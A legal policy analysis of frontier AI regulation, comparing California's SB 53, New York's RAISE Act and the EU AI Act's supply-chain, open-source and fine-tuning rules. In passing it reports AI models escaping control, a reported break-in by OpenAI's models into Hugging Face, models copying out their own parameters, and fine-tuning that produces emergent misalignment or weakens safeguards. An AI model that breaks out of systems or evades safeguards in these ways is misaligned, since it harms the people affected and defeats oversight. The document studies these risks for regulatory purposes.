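SB 53 uses a compute threshold for models and a revenue threshold for companies. A "frontier developer" has trained a general model with more than 10^26 operations, or has started training one and intends to use that many. It becomes a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. A high-revenue company that has not trained or started training such a model is in neither group.

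Every frontier developer must publish basic information about a new model and report critical safety incidents. Only large frontier developers must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The harm must come from certain causes, including expert help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, and a model that escapes control.

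New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and an amendment to it on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Hochul had complained that the original act was not specific enough, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendment, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, brings the act much closer to California's law.

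| | SB 53 | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | More than 10^26 operations | The same |
| Revenue threshold for large developers | More than $500 million, with affiliates | The same |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days after discovering it | 72 hours after learning enough to believe it happened |
| If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours |
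| Reports go to | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Registration | None | Statement every two years, plus a share of the office's costs |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first, $3 million for later ones |

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its maximum penalties were originally ten times as high, at $10 million for a first violation and $30 million after that, but an amendment reduced them, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The amendment also defined large developers by a revenue threshold instead of by compute.

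Revenue differs from the spending that Ball and Ramakrishnan had in mind. A start-up could raise $2 billion from investors and spend it all on training before it sold anything. Their sample law would cover the start-up, but neither state would count it as a large developer. It would still have the basic duties if its model passed the compute threshold. However, the civil penalty sections of both states' laws mention only large developers, so it is unclear how either state would punish the start-up for ignoring those duties.

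SB 53 regulates some of a company's internal conduct, including its governance and its protection of unreleased weights, but it does not require the company to protect a secret training method. Its whistleblower protection is broader than its other rules, because an employee responsible for safety can report a catastrophic risk from any of the company's general models. The protection would therefore cover reports about a distilled model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, although the company would not have to publish a report on that model.

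The greatest weakness of both laws is that companies largely set their own standards. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that no law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate for the risks. It also says that each of the three leading developers has weakened or worked around its own commitments in the past two years. A company violates SB 53 if it ignores its published framework, but it can change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. For the smallest company that can be penalized, the highest penalty for a single violation is 0.2% of revenue.

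### Will federal law replace the state laws?

ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* counts three states with laws that require safety frameworks for frontier AI. Congress could override (pre-empt) all of these laws. California's SB 53 explicitly yields to any federal law that pre-empts it, and California and New York may accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule on reporting incidents.

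The White House issued an executive order against state AI laws in December 2025, shortly before Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act. Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) warned that the Justice Department might challenge the act. An executive order cannot by itself repeal a state law, so the administration would have to persuade a court or Congress to override the act.

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would pre-empt state laws for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). The draft would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. It would also stop states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" (quoted in Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*).

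Courts would then have to distinguish models from applications to decide which state laws survived. A state law about hiring tools would probably survive because it targets a use, but rules for testing a model before release probably would not. SB 53's duties on internal use and whistleblowers are harder to classify, because they concern a company's conduct as well as its models. Companies would want a broad reading of "development", and states a narrow one.

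A Senate draft went further in September. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), it would give AI companies a duty of care, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Neither draft had become law by early December. President Trump said in September that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes", although ARI reports that the administration regularly prevents the release of frontier models using criteria it has not specified. If so, the federal government already controls the release of some models, but no public rule specifies which models need approval or what developers must show to get it.

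## How does the EU divide duties along the supply chain?

The EU's AI Act regulates both the model and the application, so it also has to make sure that the company that trained a model gives information to the companies that build products on it.

### Who owes what

| Actor | Main duties | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| Any provider of a general-purpose model (Article 53) | Keep technical documentation for the authorities; inform companies that build on the model; have a copyright policy; publish a summary of the training content | 2 August 2025 |
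| Provider of a systemic-risk model (Article 55, in addition to Article 53) | Evaluate the model, including by attacking it; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; secure the model and its hardware | 2 August 2025 |
| Provider of a high-risk system (Article 16) | Manage risks; meet standards for data, accuracy, logging and human oversight; write documentation and instructions; pass a conformity assessment; register the system; correct faults | 2 December 2027 for listed uses, 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
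| Deployer of a high-risk system (Article 26) | Follow the instructions; assign competent people to oversee the system; use suitable input data; monitor it and suspend it if it becomes dangerous; keep logs; tell the people affected | The same |

A conformity assessment checks that a product meets the legal requirements before it goes on sale. For most of the listed uses, including emergency triage, the provider carries out the assessment itself.

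Reed and colleagues point out that most of a deployer's duties are duties of care. A hospital must have a working system of oversight, but it need not guarantee that no patient will be harmed. They treat only the duty to suspend the system as absolute, and it begins when the hospital has reason to think there is a risk. They also argue that regulation can discourage good monitoring, because a company that monitors little can plead ignorance and avoid collecting evidence against itself. Article 26 partly addresses this by requiring deployers to monitor, but only on the basis of the provider's instructions. If the triage firm's instructions require very little monitoring, the hospital may seldom find a reason to suspend the assistant.

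Articles 53 and 55 are short, and most of the practical detail is in a code of practice that independent experts wrote in 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the last chapter applies only to systemic-risk models. According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, the Commission and the member states have confirmed that the code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance.

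Signing the code is voluntary. The European Commission says it will concentrate on whether signatories follow the code, and it may reduce the fines of those that do. A company that does not sign has to explain how it complies by other means, for example by comparing its own measures with the code's, and may receive more requests for information. A signatory can leave out a chapter but loses that chapter's benefits. Following the code does not create a legal presumption of compliance.

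### What the model provider must pass on

A model provider writes two sets of documents. One is for the authorities and describes how the provider trained and tested the model, including the evaluation results. The other is for companies that want to build the model into their own systems.

The second set must give these companies a good understanding of what the model can and cannot do, and enable them to carry out their own duties. Annex XII of the Act lists the minimum contents, including the model's intended tasks, its acceptable-use policy, the longest input it accepts, the technical means of integrating it, and the type and origin of its training data. The list does not include test results, so the triage firm can expect to learn that the model sometimes misunderstands abbreviations, but not necessarily how often. The provider may also protect its trade secrets.

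The code of practice goes somewhat further. Signatories promise to answer a builder's request for additional information that it needs to understand the model or comply with the Act, normally within 14 days, though the builder has to know what to ask for.

Even a helpful provider can describe only a model's general weaknesses. Reed and colleagues give the example of a bank that uses the same model in Frankfurt and London, where the risks differ. The provider has to document known risks of bias in the training data, but it does not have to predict how they will affect each branch, and it probably couldn't.

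The high-risk rules will also require a written contract. Under Article 25(4), the provider of a high-risk system and any supplier of a model, tool or component for it must agree on the information, technical access and other help the supplier will give. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed the high-risk rules, extended this duty to cover AI models and made breaches punishable by fines. For the triage firm, such a contract could be more useful than the Annex XII documents, because it could require the model provider to supply error rates on medical text and give a month's notice before replacing the model. However, the Act doesn't specify what happens if a large provider offers every customer the same minimal contract.

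### What the open-source exemption removes

Providers that release a model openly are exempt from writing either set of documents and, if they are based outside the EU, from appointing a representative there. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content, because publishing a model's parameters reveals little about the data used to train it. The exemption does not cover systemic-risk models.

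To qualify, a provider must publish the model's parameters and information about its architecture and use. The licence must let anyone use, change and redistribute the model. The European Commission excludes licences that allow only research, or that require a separate agreement once a product has a certain number of users. It also excludes models from which providers earn money indirectly, such as a model available only on the provider's own website, with advertisements. A licence may still contain proportionate safety restrictions, such as a ban on particular uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, perhaps including emergency triage.

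If the triage firm switched to an open model, it could test its own copy as much as it liked, and nobody else could suddenly replace the model. But it would have no right to the documents that a closed provider owes its customers. It would have only the public information on the model's use, which must at least describe the model's capabilities and limitations.

Article 25(4) exempts suppliers of free and open-source tools and components from the written agreement, but expressly not suppliers of general-purpose models. Read literally, this would require the publisher of an open model to have an agreement with every firm that builds a high-risk product on it, including firms the publisher doesn't know about. The licence could perhaps serve as the agreement, although under most open licences the publisher provides the model as is and doesn't promise any help.

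### How someone else becomes the provider

Article 25 makes a distributor, importer, deployer or any other third party the provider of a high-risk system in three situations:

- **Rebranding.** It puts its own name on a high-risk system that is already on the market. A contract may divide the work differently.
- **Substantial modification.** It changes a high-risk system in a way that the original conformity assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance or the system's intended purpose. A hospital group might remove the step in which a nurse confirms each urgency level.
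- **Repurposing.** It uses a system that was not high-risk, such as a general chatbot, for a purpose that makes it high-risk.

The new provider takes on the duties in Article 16, and the original company stops being the provider of that system. It remains the provider of the unaltered version that other customers use. Changes to a general-purpose model itself follow separate rules.

The original company must still help. The 2026 amendment specifies that it must supply technical documentation good enough to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and ways the system fails, and give targeted access for testing. If it refuses, it faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two.

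The original company can avoid the duty to help by stating clearly that nobody may turn its AI system into a high-risk one. This exemption makes sense only for repurposing, because a system that is already high-risk, such as a triage assistant, can't be turned into one. The wording is also clumsy, because it cancels the whole paragraph, including the sentence under which the original company stops being the provider. The lawmakers presumably meant to remove only the duty to help, because the exemption states that the company "therefore" doesn't have to cooperate or hand over documents.

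The amendment lists what a company must hand over if it hasn't ruled out high-risk uses, and adds a fine. Companies can still avoid these duties as easily as before by ruling out such uses. A chatbot company that wants hospitals and employers as customers may prefer to help them, but the obvious response for other companies is to add a sentence to their terms of use. The Commission has to issue guidelines on Article 25, which could require more than that, such as a notice that users see when they ask for help with a high-risk task.

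The same regulation gives disclaimers much less weight in its new ban on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban, which took effect on 2 December 2026, covers systems designed for this purpose. It also covers systems whose design makes such images a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result, unless the provider has adequate safeguards, and a disclaimer in the terms would not be enough. The European Parliament and Council were therefore able to write a rule based on what a system foreseeably does, but for high-risk uses they kept one based on what the provider says.

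### The firm sells its assistant for triage

Suppose the high-risk rules already apply, and the model provider's terms allow the firm to use its model in hospitals.

The model provider owes its Article 53 duties whether or not anyone uses the model for triage. If the model is in the systemic-risk category, the provider also owes the Article 55 duties, but these concern large-scale dangers to public health or security. They don't require the provider to check whether the model puts patients with chest pain in the right order.

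The firm must meet all the obligations in Article 16. The hospital must meet the deployer's obligations in Article 26 and tell patients that it uses a high-risk system to help decide how urgent their cases are. If the hospital is public or provides a public service, Article 27 also requires it to assess the assistant's effects on fundamental rights before first using it.

The firm is the party most likely to lack information. It can run 5,000 old triage notes through the assistant and might find that women with chest pain receive lower urgency levels than men with the same symptoms. It could then change the assistant's instructions and test again. But it can't tell whether the training data caused the problem, because it knows only the type and origin of that data. Its test results may also no longer hold after the provider updates the model.

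The hospital depends on the firm's instructions, so it also lacks any information the firm lacks. If the hospital notices a risk, it must tell the firm, which must then investigate, inform the authorities and tell its other customers. Article 20 lists who must be told when a system needs correcting, but it does not include the company that supplied the model. Unless the written agreement requires someone to notify that company, it may not hear about the fault, even though it is the only one able to repair the model for everyone.

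### The hospital uses a general chatbot against its terms

Now suppose the hospital has no triage assistant. Its managers tell nurses to paste their notes into a general chatbot and ask how urgent each case is. The chatbot's terms forbid emergency triage.

The chatbot company owes the duties for its model and must make clear to users that they are talking to a machine, but it has no duties for triage. Because the hospital repurposed the chatbot for triage, Article 25 makes the hospital the provider of a high-risk system. The hospital therefore owes the duties in Article 16 as well as those in Article 26.

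The hospital can't carry out these duties. It would have to document how developers built the system, set up risk management for a model it has never tested, and declare that the chatbot meets the Act's standards for accuracy. The chatbot company doesn't have to help, because of the ban in its terms. Article 53 probably doesn't help either, because it requires model providers to give information to companies that intend to build the model into their own systems, and the hospital hasn't built anything.

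In practice, the Act bars the hospital from using the chatbot for triage. That seems right, since the hospital ignored a warning and can buy a product tested for that purpose. But the Act imposes this ban in an odd way, by giving the hospital a long list of duties and then allowing another company to withhold what the hospital needs to carry them out.

The result also depends on someone noticing that the hospital has become a provider. Its managers may not realise it. The chatbot company could perhaps detect thousands of triage notes arriving from one customer, but Article 25 doesn't require it to look. A regulator would have a better case against the company if it advertised the chatbot to emergency departments while forbidding triage in its terms. Marketing counts towards a system's intended purpose, so the advertisements could make the company itself the provider of a high-risk system.

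Responsibility is harder to assign if a single nurse uses the chatbot to rank patients on a private account, against the hospital's rules. The hospital could say that it isn't using the chatbot under its own authority. The exception for personal use doesn't cover the nurse, who is at work. A literal reading of the Act could make the nurse the provider of a high-risk AI system, with a duty to register it in an EU database. No sensible regulator would insist on that, but then nobody is responsible under the Act for how the chatbot ranks patients.

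### When the model's maker has excluded the EU

A company outside Europe may not want to comply with the Act. Suppose an American company licenses a model to a Canadian firm, which builds a triage assistant on it and sells the assistant to a hospital in Lyon. The American company has never offered its model in the EU.

Suppose a Canadian firm builds an American company's model into an assistant and sells the assistant in the EU. The European Commission treats the model as placed on the EU market once the assistant is on sale there (section 3.1.3 of its guidelines on general-purpose AI models). The American company is normally the model's provider and owes the duties in Article 53 of the AI Act. It can avoid this by excluding the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way", and the exclusion must cover building the model into products intended for the EU. The Canadian firm then becomes the provider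 of both the model and the assistant.

This rule prevents a company from bringing an undocumented model into Europe inside someone else's product, but it places the duties on a firm that didn't train the model. The Canadian firm would have to publish a summary of training data it has never seen and document tests it did not run. If the model were in the systemic-risk category, the firm would presumably also have to secure parameters that may be on the American company's servers. As with the hospital and the chatbot, in practice the firm couldn't sell its product unless it persuaded the American company to cooperate.

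An exclusion has to be thorough to work. Meta's 2025 licence for its Llama 4 models denies people and companies based in the EU the right to use them, but exempts end users of products containing the models. This is probably not a clear exclusion under the Commission's test, because a foreign firm could still sell such a product in Europe. Meta would then remain the provider. However, the Commission's guidelines aren't binding, and a court could disagree.

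### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce the duties for model providers since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test models, order a provider to reduce risks or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies that first offered a model before August 2025 have until August 2027 to make it comply.

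Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about Article 55. Mätzler says the approach until then had been very cooperative. The AI Office now assumes that companies have checked whether their models count as general-purpose or systemic-risk, written their documentation, and either signed the code or found another way to comply.

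The AI Office has also opened a channel for companies to report the provider of a model they build on. The triage firm could use this channel if the model provider refused to supply the Annex XII documents, although a small firm may hesitate to complain about a supplier it can't easily replace.

The new powers took effect just after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July. Yicai reported that Brando Benifei, who helped lead the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. The AI Office interprets the duty to report serious incidents as covering serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model, including cases where a model copies its own parameters out of the company. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesman who said on 11 September that in extreme cases "we can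 also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". By late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). These early steps concern only the model layer.

### One supervisor or two

The Commission supervises models, and national authorities supervise most systems. Under that split, a company that makes both could have had to answer to two regulators for one product. The 2026 regulation gives the AI Office sole responsibility for a system if the company that provides it, or another company in the same group, also developed the general-purpose model it runs on. This rule has exceptions for AI in regulated products, critical infrastructure and the courts, and for some systems provided by police forces, border authorities and banks. The AI Office also supervises AI built into the largest online platforms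 and search engines.

For these systems, the AI Office can enter a company's premises, copy its records and order it to give access to the system. It can charge a daily penalty of up to 5% of average daily turnover until the company cooperates. A national authority that suspects a violation can ask the AI Office to act, and the AI Office must answer within four months.

The small triage firm would answer to its national authority. If the model provider bought the firm, the AI Office would take over, even if the assistant stayed the same. The hospital would remain under national supervision in either case. Having one regulator for the model and the product makes sense for finding faults, because it could examine both. But this also makes the AI Office responsible for hospital and recruitment software that national specialists may understand better.

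### What the gap in dates means

Accounts of the 2026 regulation give different adoption dates. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, for example, refers to June, when the European Parliament adopted it. According to the Official Journal, Parliament adopted its position on 16 June and the Council approved it on 29 June. The two institutions signed the regulation on 8 July, the date in its title. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force three days later.

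The regulation postponed Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems. Article 25 is in Section 3, so its rules on repurposing, handing over documents and written agreements are postponed too. In December 2026, a hospital that uses a general chatbot for triage will not become a provider under the Act, and the chatbot company will have no duty to help it, even without a disclaimer.

For 16 months, then, the Commission can enforce model providers' duties while the rules for listed high-risk uses have not begun. For AI in regulated products, the gap is two years. How much the gap matters depends on the danger. Help with malware comes from the model, and the duties meant to prevent it are in force. But if a triage error arises because a general model misreads a nurse's abbreviations, the model provider doesn't have to test for it, and the downstream firm won't have to until the high-risk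 rules begin. That firm already has a right to information about the model, but the high-risk rules don't yet require it to act on that information. Other laws, such as those on data protection and negligence, still apply.

The high-risk rules generally won't apply to a system that was on the market before the start date unless its design changes significantly, and one lawful sale is enough to exempt later copies of the same type. If the triage firm sells its first copy in November 2027, it can keep selling unchanged copies without meeting the new requirements. Systems meant for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030. It isn't clear whether the exemption survives when the model provider replaces the model behind the assistant. The firm has changed nothing, but the part of the system that judges urgency is new, so it would be hard to call the design unchanged. A firm that wants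 to keep its exemption therefore has a reason to stay on an old model.

Raposo thinks the high-risk rules demand too much, and complains that the regulation delayed them without fixing them. It did leave the duties in Article 16 largely unchanged, and the firm will face most of them in December 2027 much as it would have in August 2026. The case for the delay is practical. The technical standards that explain how to meet those duties were late, and so were the national authorities. According to Yicai, by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which office would be the contact point for supervising AI systems. Without the delay, the firm would have had to prove compliance without those standards, in many countries to a regulator that was not ready. Still, the scheme divides responsibility between two layers, and it protects patients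 much less when only one of them is working.

### Agents with several suppliers

The Act doesn't mention AI agents, but they count as AI systems. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that when an agent is built on another company's general-purpose model, the Act regulates the model and the agent separately, and the two often have different providers. They found that the AI Office had issued no guidance specifically on agents by early 2026.

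Suppose the triage firm turns its assistant into an agent that reads patients' records and suggests blood tests. The firm uses a framework, ready-made software for connecting a model to tools. An IT contractor then connects the agent to twelve hospitals' laboratory software, lets it order the tests itself, and sells it under the contractor's own name. Reed and colleagues note that a chain may have several such companies in the middle, working one after another or side by side.

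The Act can assign duties along this chain. The contractor becomes the provider because it has rebranded the agent, and probably also because the power to order tests is a substantial modification. The firm must give the contractor its documentation and can't disclaim this duty, since its product was already high-risk. The makers of the framework and the laboratory software are suppliers and need written agreements, unless they publish their software under an open-source licence. Each hospital is a deployer. The main drawback is that the contractor, which may have only two engineers, is responsible for a system that others mostly built.

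A deployer that takes an openly released model, puts it in an agent framework and connects it to a live database has developed a new system for its own use. It is therefore both the provider and the deployer of that system, and if the use is high-risk it has both sets of duties. *Mind The Gap* (2026) overstates the problem when it argues that the division between provider and deployer collapses in this case. The paper also says the original developer can't foresee any of an agent's intermediate steps. The developer may not be able to predict their sequence, but whoever builds the agent knows which actions it has permission to take, such as ordering blood tests.

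These duties are harder to apply when the supply chain changes while an agent is working. Some agents can choose new tools or ask other companies' agents for help. If the triage agent sends a heart trace to an outside agent for interpretation, that agent's maker becomes a supplier to a high-risk system, though neither company decided this. Article 25(4) requires a written agreement, but neither company knew beforehand whom to make it with. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) says that reducing risk along the chain depends on measures by several companies and on timely access to what each of them knows. Companies have no time to arrange this when an agent picks its suppliers in seconds.

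Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. They tell providers to begin with a complete inventory of the agent's actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects. For triage, the contractor could limit the agent to a fixed list of tools and outside agents, with an agreement for each. The agent would be less flexible, but the Act's roles would fit again. This loss of flexibility seems reasonable in an emergency department, but it would matter much more for a general assistant whose main attraction is that it can use any service on the internet.

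Allocating duties in advance doesn't settle who pays after an accident. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) finds that no legal regime yet divides responsibility among the model provider, the framework's maker, the tool operator, the deployer and the human reviewer, and that no court has ruled on an agent's act as such. It warns that the reviewer may become a "moral crumple zone", the researcher Madeleine Elish's term for a person who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. A nurse who has to approve forty of the agent's orders an hour could easily end up in that position. The paper proposes keeping a record of what the reviewer could see at the time. The hospital can do this only if the contractor has built the agent to produce such a record.

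## When does changing a model make someone its provider?

As a customer, the triage firm owes none of a model provider's duties. That could change if it trains the rented model further on old triage notes, because the altered parameters would be partly its own work. Recital 97 of the AI Act recognises that modifying or fine-tuning a general-purpose model can produce a new model. The Act doesn't specify when the company making the change becomes the new model's provider, and Article 25 covers only changes to systems. Sun and colleagues attribute the uncertainty partly to the lack of a definition of a model and partly to the lack of any measure of how much change is enough.

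### The Commission's test

In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission treats a downstream modifier as a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The idea comes from EU product law, under which a product may count as new after an overhaul meant to change its original performance, purpose or type.

Compute is again the indicator. Whoever modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified version if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. The Commission expects a change of that size to matter to authorities and to companies building on the model, and to involve enough new data to raise copyright questions.

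The guidelines call this criterion indicative, so a company that used less compute but changed the model significantly could in principle be a provider. The European Commission's *General FAQ* is less flexible, saying that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" they exceed the one-third compute threshold. In the law firm CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, the company that remains a system provider uses far less than a third and also doesn't materially change the model. None of these sources settles whether a company becomes a provider if its modification uses little compute but has a large effect.

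It may also be unclear who modified the model. If the triage firm supplies the notes but the training runs on the model provider's servers, the firm never controls the weights. The Commission says control of the weights may be an important factor and leaves the question to be decided case by case.

### Working out the third

A model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, gives these figures under the usual formula:

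> original training: 6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion = 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP
>
> one third of that: 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP
>
> further training on 100 million tokens: 6 × 8 billion × 100 million = 4.8 × 10^18 FLOP

A hundred million tokens is about a million triage notes of 100 tokens each. Training on them uses 1/50,000 of the threshold amount of compute.

The number of parameters is the same in both calculations, so it cancels out. A company that retrains the whole model passes the threshold when it uses more than a third as many tokens as the original developer, or 5 trillion in this case. If 300 hospitals each saw 200 emergency patients a day, their nurses would need more than 2,000 years to write that many tokens.

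The Commission made the threshold relative so that it would treat large and small models equally, since training a larger model on the same data takes more compute. But the threshold still differs between models of the same size if they were trained on different amounts of data. For another 8-billion-parameter model trained on only 1.5 trillion tokens, it would be 500 billion tokens. A company that trained both models on a further trillion tokens would become the provider of only the one originally trained on less data.

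The Commission accepts that few modifications may currently reach the threshold and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking. *The regulation of fine-tuning* (Hacker and Holweg, 2025) cites an estimate that the later stages of training may have used 40% of the total compute for OpenAI's o1, which would be two thirds of the compute used before those stages. A company that used the same proportion of compute to modify someone else's model would be well over the threshold.

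### When the original figure is secret

Many providers don't publish their training compute. A modifier that can't be expected to know the figure, and can't estimate it, uses a substitute:

| Original model | Substitute threshold for the modification |
|---|---|
| General-purpose, without systemic risk | A third of 10^23, about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP |
| Systemic-risk | A third of 10^25, about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP |

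For the 8-billion-parameter model, the substitute lowers the threshold from 5 trillion tokens to about 700 billion. A modifier therefore normally gains no advantage from not knowing the figure, because most original models in each category will have used at least the amount on which the substitute is based.

Under section 3.2.2 of the guidelines, if a modifier becomes the provider of a modified systemic-risk model, the Commission presumes that the new model also has high-impact capabilities. The modifier must then notify the Commission and carry out the extra duties for systemic-risk models. The Commission reasons that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risk. This implies that the original provider should foresee the effects of smaller modifications, though the guidelines don't say so.

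As Hacker and Holweg describe it, the consultation draft would also have made a modifier a provider if its work took the combined compute past 10^25 FLOP for the first time. The final section 3.2.2 lacks this trigger. If a company adds 2 × 10^24 FLOP to a model trained with 9 × 10^24, the total of 1.1 × 10^25 is above the systemic-risk threshold. But the addition is only 22% of the original compute, so the one-third rule doesn't make the company a provider. The original developer didn't train a model above the threshold either. The Commission could still argue that the systemic risk had changed significantly, but it would first have to find out about the modification.

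Section 3.2 also doesn't cover how to treat a series of changes. Four companies could each add 30% of the original compute, one after another, and more than double the total without any of them exceeding the threshold.

### Duties limited to the change

Under Recital 109, the duties of a modifier that becomes a provider cover only the modification. A company that trained the 8-billion-parameter model on 6 trillion tokens of medical text would add information about that training to the existing documentation. Its copyright policy and public summary would cover the medical text but not the original 15 trillion tokens, about which it may know almost nothing. A company based outside the EU would normally also need a representative there.

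The guidelines state this limit for the documentation and copyright duties but not for the systemic-risk duties. The limit would be hard to apply there, because the danger may come from the new training combined with abilities the model already had.

### What a little training can do

Hacker and Holweg argue that compute may be a poor indicator because small modifications can have large effects. They point to emergent misalignment, in which narrow training changes a model's behaviour in unrelated areas.

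Betley and colleagues introduced the term in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered programming requests with insecure code without mentioning the flaws. They then asked it eight questions unrelated to programming. It gave misaligned answers, such as malicious advice, about 20% of the time, while the original model gave none. A model trained on examples in which users asked for insecure code for a security class didn't develop the problem.

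Even at 1,000 tokens each, 6,000 examples would total 6 million tokens, far fewer than in the triage calculation. The researchers selected the eight questions, so the 20% isn't an estimate of how often the model would misbehave in ordinary use. But the comparison with the security class suggests that the effect depended on what the examples implied about the assistant, which a compute figure can't measure.

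*Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) includes a report on a fine-tuned model whose rate of recommending urgent care fell from 29.0% to 10.8%. Partly reversing the change inside one layer raised the rate to 22.6%. The report demonstrates a format for documenting changes in behaviour, so it is weaker evidence than an experiment designed to measure how common such changes are. Still, a triage firm would need to know about a drop like this, however little compute the fine-tuning used.

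*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) cites earlier research in which fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used data unintentionally weakened models' safeguards. It also cites a review of methods for improving finished models. Most of these methods raised benchmark scores at least as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

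These studies show that small modifications can be dangerous, but not that most are. Williams and colleagues found surprisingly few verifiable cases of real harm from modified models, partly because it is hard to prove that a modification caused the harm.

The high-risk rules will eventually require the firm to test the finished triage assistant, whoever counts as the model's provider. A general chatbot isn't a high-risk system, so those rules don't require anyone to test it. Hacker and Holweg imagine an organisation that fine-tunes a systemic-risk model on hate speech. If the organisation isn't a provider, it has no duty to assess the new risk, and the original provider didn't make the change. *The Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* also lists fine-tuning among the areas where the Act's scope may create loopholes.

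### Who should deal with risky changes?

Williams and colleagues compare three approaches, which lawmakers could combine.

Direct duties on modifiers would let a regulator act against the company that made a model more dangerous. Well-meaning companies would also learn what to check, and regulators could use even a simple register to see who was changing which models. But there are very many modifiers. The model-sharing site Hugging Face reportedly hosted more than 900,000 models, many of them apparently modified versions of others. The costs would fall most heavily on start-ups, some of which might leave the market or ignore the rules. Some modifiers also lack the access they need to find or correct a problem.

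**Duties on the original provider** would keep the number of regulated companies small. The provider could monitor fine-tuning on its servers, check who its customers are, restrict some changes and leave a safety margin in its risk assessment. Many providers say they already do some of this. But the regulator might be unable to act against a modifier that evaded the restrictions, and a provider could set up a subsidiary to do training it was forbidden to do itself. Providers might also become too restrictive or store customers' data for longer to monitor them.

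Many of these measures wouldn't work for openly released models, because the provider can't see what people do with their copies. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) warns that licence restrictions could also put the Act's open-source exemption at risk, since the licence must allow people to modify the model.

**Guidance or liability** would need no new regulatory regime. Governments could try out voluntary standards before making them compulsory, while courts could deal with unforeseen dangers and impose costs only after harm occurs. But thousands of small companies may ignore the guidance, claimants may be unable to prove what went wrong inside a model, and case law develops slowly.

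Williams and colleagues recommend issuing voluntary guidance now and, whenever lawmakers regulate a model, requiring its original provider to consider likely modifications. They would place duties directly on modifiers only if harm continued. In their sketch, these duties would apply to anyone who modifies an already regulated model and either knowingly makes a significant change to its safeguards or has other reasons to think the risk may have become unacceptable. That person would have to register and show that the risk was still acceptable or under control.

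This sketch would cover a deliberate removal of safeguards that used very little compute. It would be less effective against accidental damage. A triage firm could weaken the safeguards without noticing or having any reason to suspect it, and the firm would be more likely to stay outside the rule if it didn't test.

### Sorting changes by type

Hacker and Holweg keep the one-third threshold but add "consequence scanning", a structured check of what could go wrong because of the change. A modifier would become a provider if it crossed the threshold or the scan revealed a major new risk, unless it had extensive evidence to the contrary. They apply the test to each type of change:

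| Change | Usual result | Main exception or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a retrieval database | Not a provider | Catastrophic risks, such as documents from a nuclear oversight agency |
| Writing a system prompt | Not a provider | Instructions to produce hate speech or deception |
| Light fine-tuning | Not a provider | Data that creates a serious risk, such as news reports leading to false accusations |
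| Training on human or AI feedback | Provider | Tests show that the risks are stable |
| Altering parameters to disable safeguards | Provider | None given |
| Distillation into a smaller model | Provider of a new model | None given |

The table makes the test easier to use and covers dangerous changes that need little compute. Its weakness is that someone can become a model's provider without changing its parameters. A system prompt isn't part of the model, so a prompt that produces hate speech is better treated as a fault in the system. Hacker and Holweg themselves use similar reasoning when they leave an outdated database of machine manuals to negligence law.

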